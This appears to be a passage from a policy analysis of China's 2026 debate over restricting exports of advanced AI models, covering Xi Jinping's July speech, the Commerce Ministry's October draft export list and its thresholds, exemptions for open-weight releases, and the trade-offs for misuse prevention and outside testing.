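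On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The consultancy Trivium China (2026) took this to mean that China would not abandon open source while it had a chance to attract foreign users to its technology. But Xi also called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes his call for new laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

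Officials' actions at the time support Webster's reading. Ten days before the speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS says the options went as far as barring public release. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that officials discussed limiting funding for AI startups and making the theft or leak of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law.

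Chinese scholars had been working on a more detailed system. At a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to register basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would generally not publish technology central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to forbid the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, Huang's rule would cover GLM-5.3 and most other capable programming models.

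### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The Commerce Ministry's announcement invited comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026). Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or come under foreign control. They must name the recipient and describe the technology and its purpose.

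Under China's draft rules, a large model falls into the restricted category if it meets any one of three conditions, according to 荣 (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*: its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it has at least 2 trillion weights, or it ranks among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3 exceeds the size limit, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion weights but ranks in the top ten. The controls apply to neither model because the draft, like American law, exempts technology that is already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the size limit, but it isn't exempt because it is closed.

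谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report for the state news agency Xinhua that China's draft export rules would give developers automatic licences for new open-source releases of AI technology, more or less as soon as they file. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would need a licence if the model is not already public. The draft does not cover access through an API, a website or an app, so it treats hosted access as a service. In June, the US Commerce Department treated hosted access to Anthropic's models as an export.

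CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open models. The first weeks gave little sign of a shift. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and released models openly by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which relies on an account affiliated with state television. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the registration rule was in force. But registration can give officials advance notice of a major release, and they could easily make an automatic licence conditional later. Beijing has not yet decided to stop publication, but it has built most of what it would need to do so.

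The draft is better designed to protect China's technology than to prevent misuse. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesman gave misuse by non-state groups as one reason for the controls, and the draft would ban exports of technology for AI-driven malicious code. But the spokesman also promised to remove technology from the list once it is no longer advanced, even though a model that drops out of the world's top ten can help a criminal as much as before. The size limit is also a poor measure of danger, since GLM-5.3, with 753 billion weights, is far below it.

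If Beijing started refusing licences, the PLA would keep its access to China's best models, while criminals abroad would be left with older ones. American companies would lose the next versions of models they have built products on. Outside testers would lose a lot, because China's open models are the most capable ones they can retrain and examine without a developer's permission. The state-affiliated account 玉渊谭天, in *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, makes much the same argument for openness as the American companies did in July. It says training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing one takes far fewer, so published weights let many more institutions, including governments, look for faults and reproduce them.
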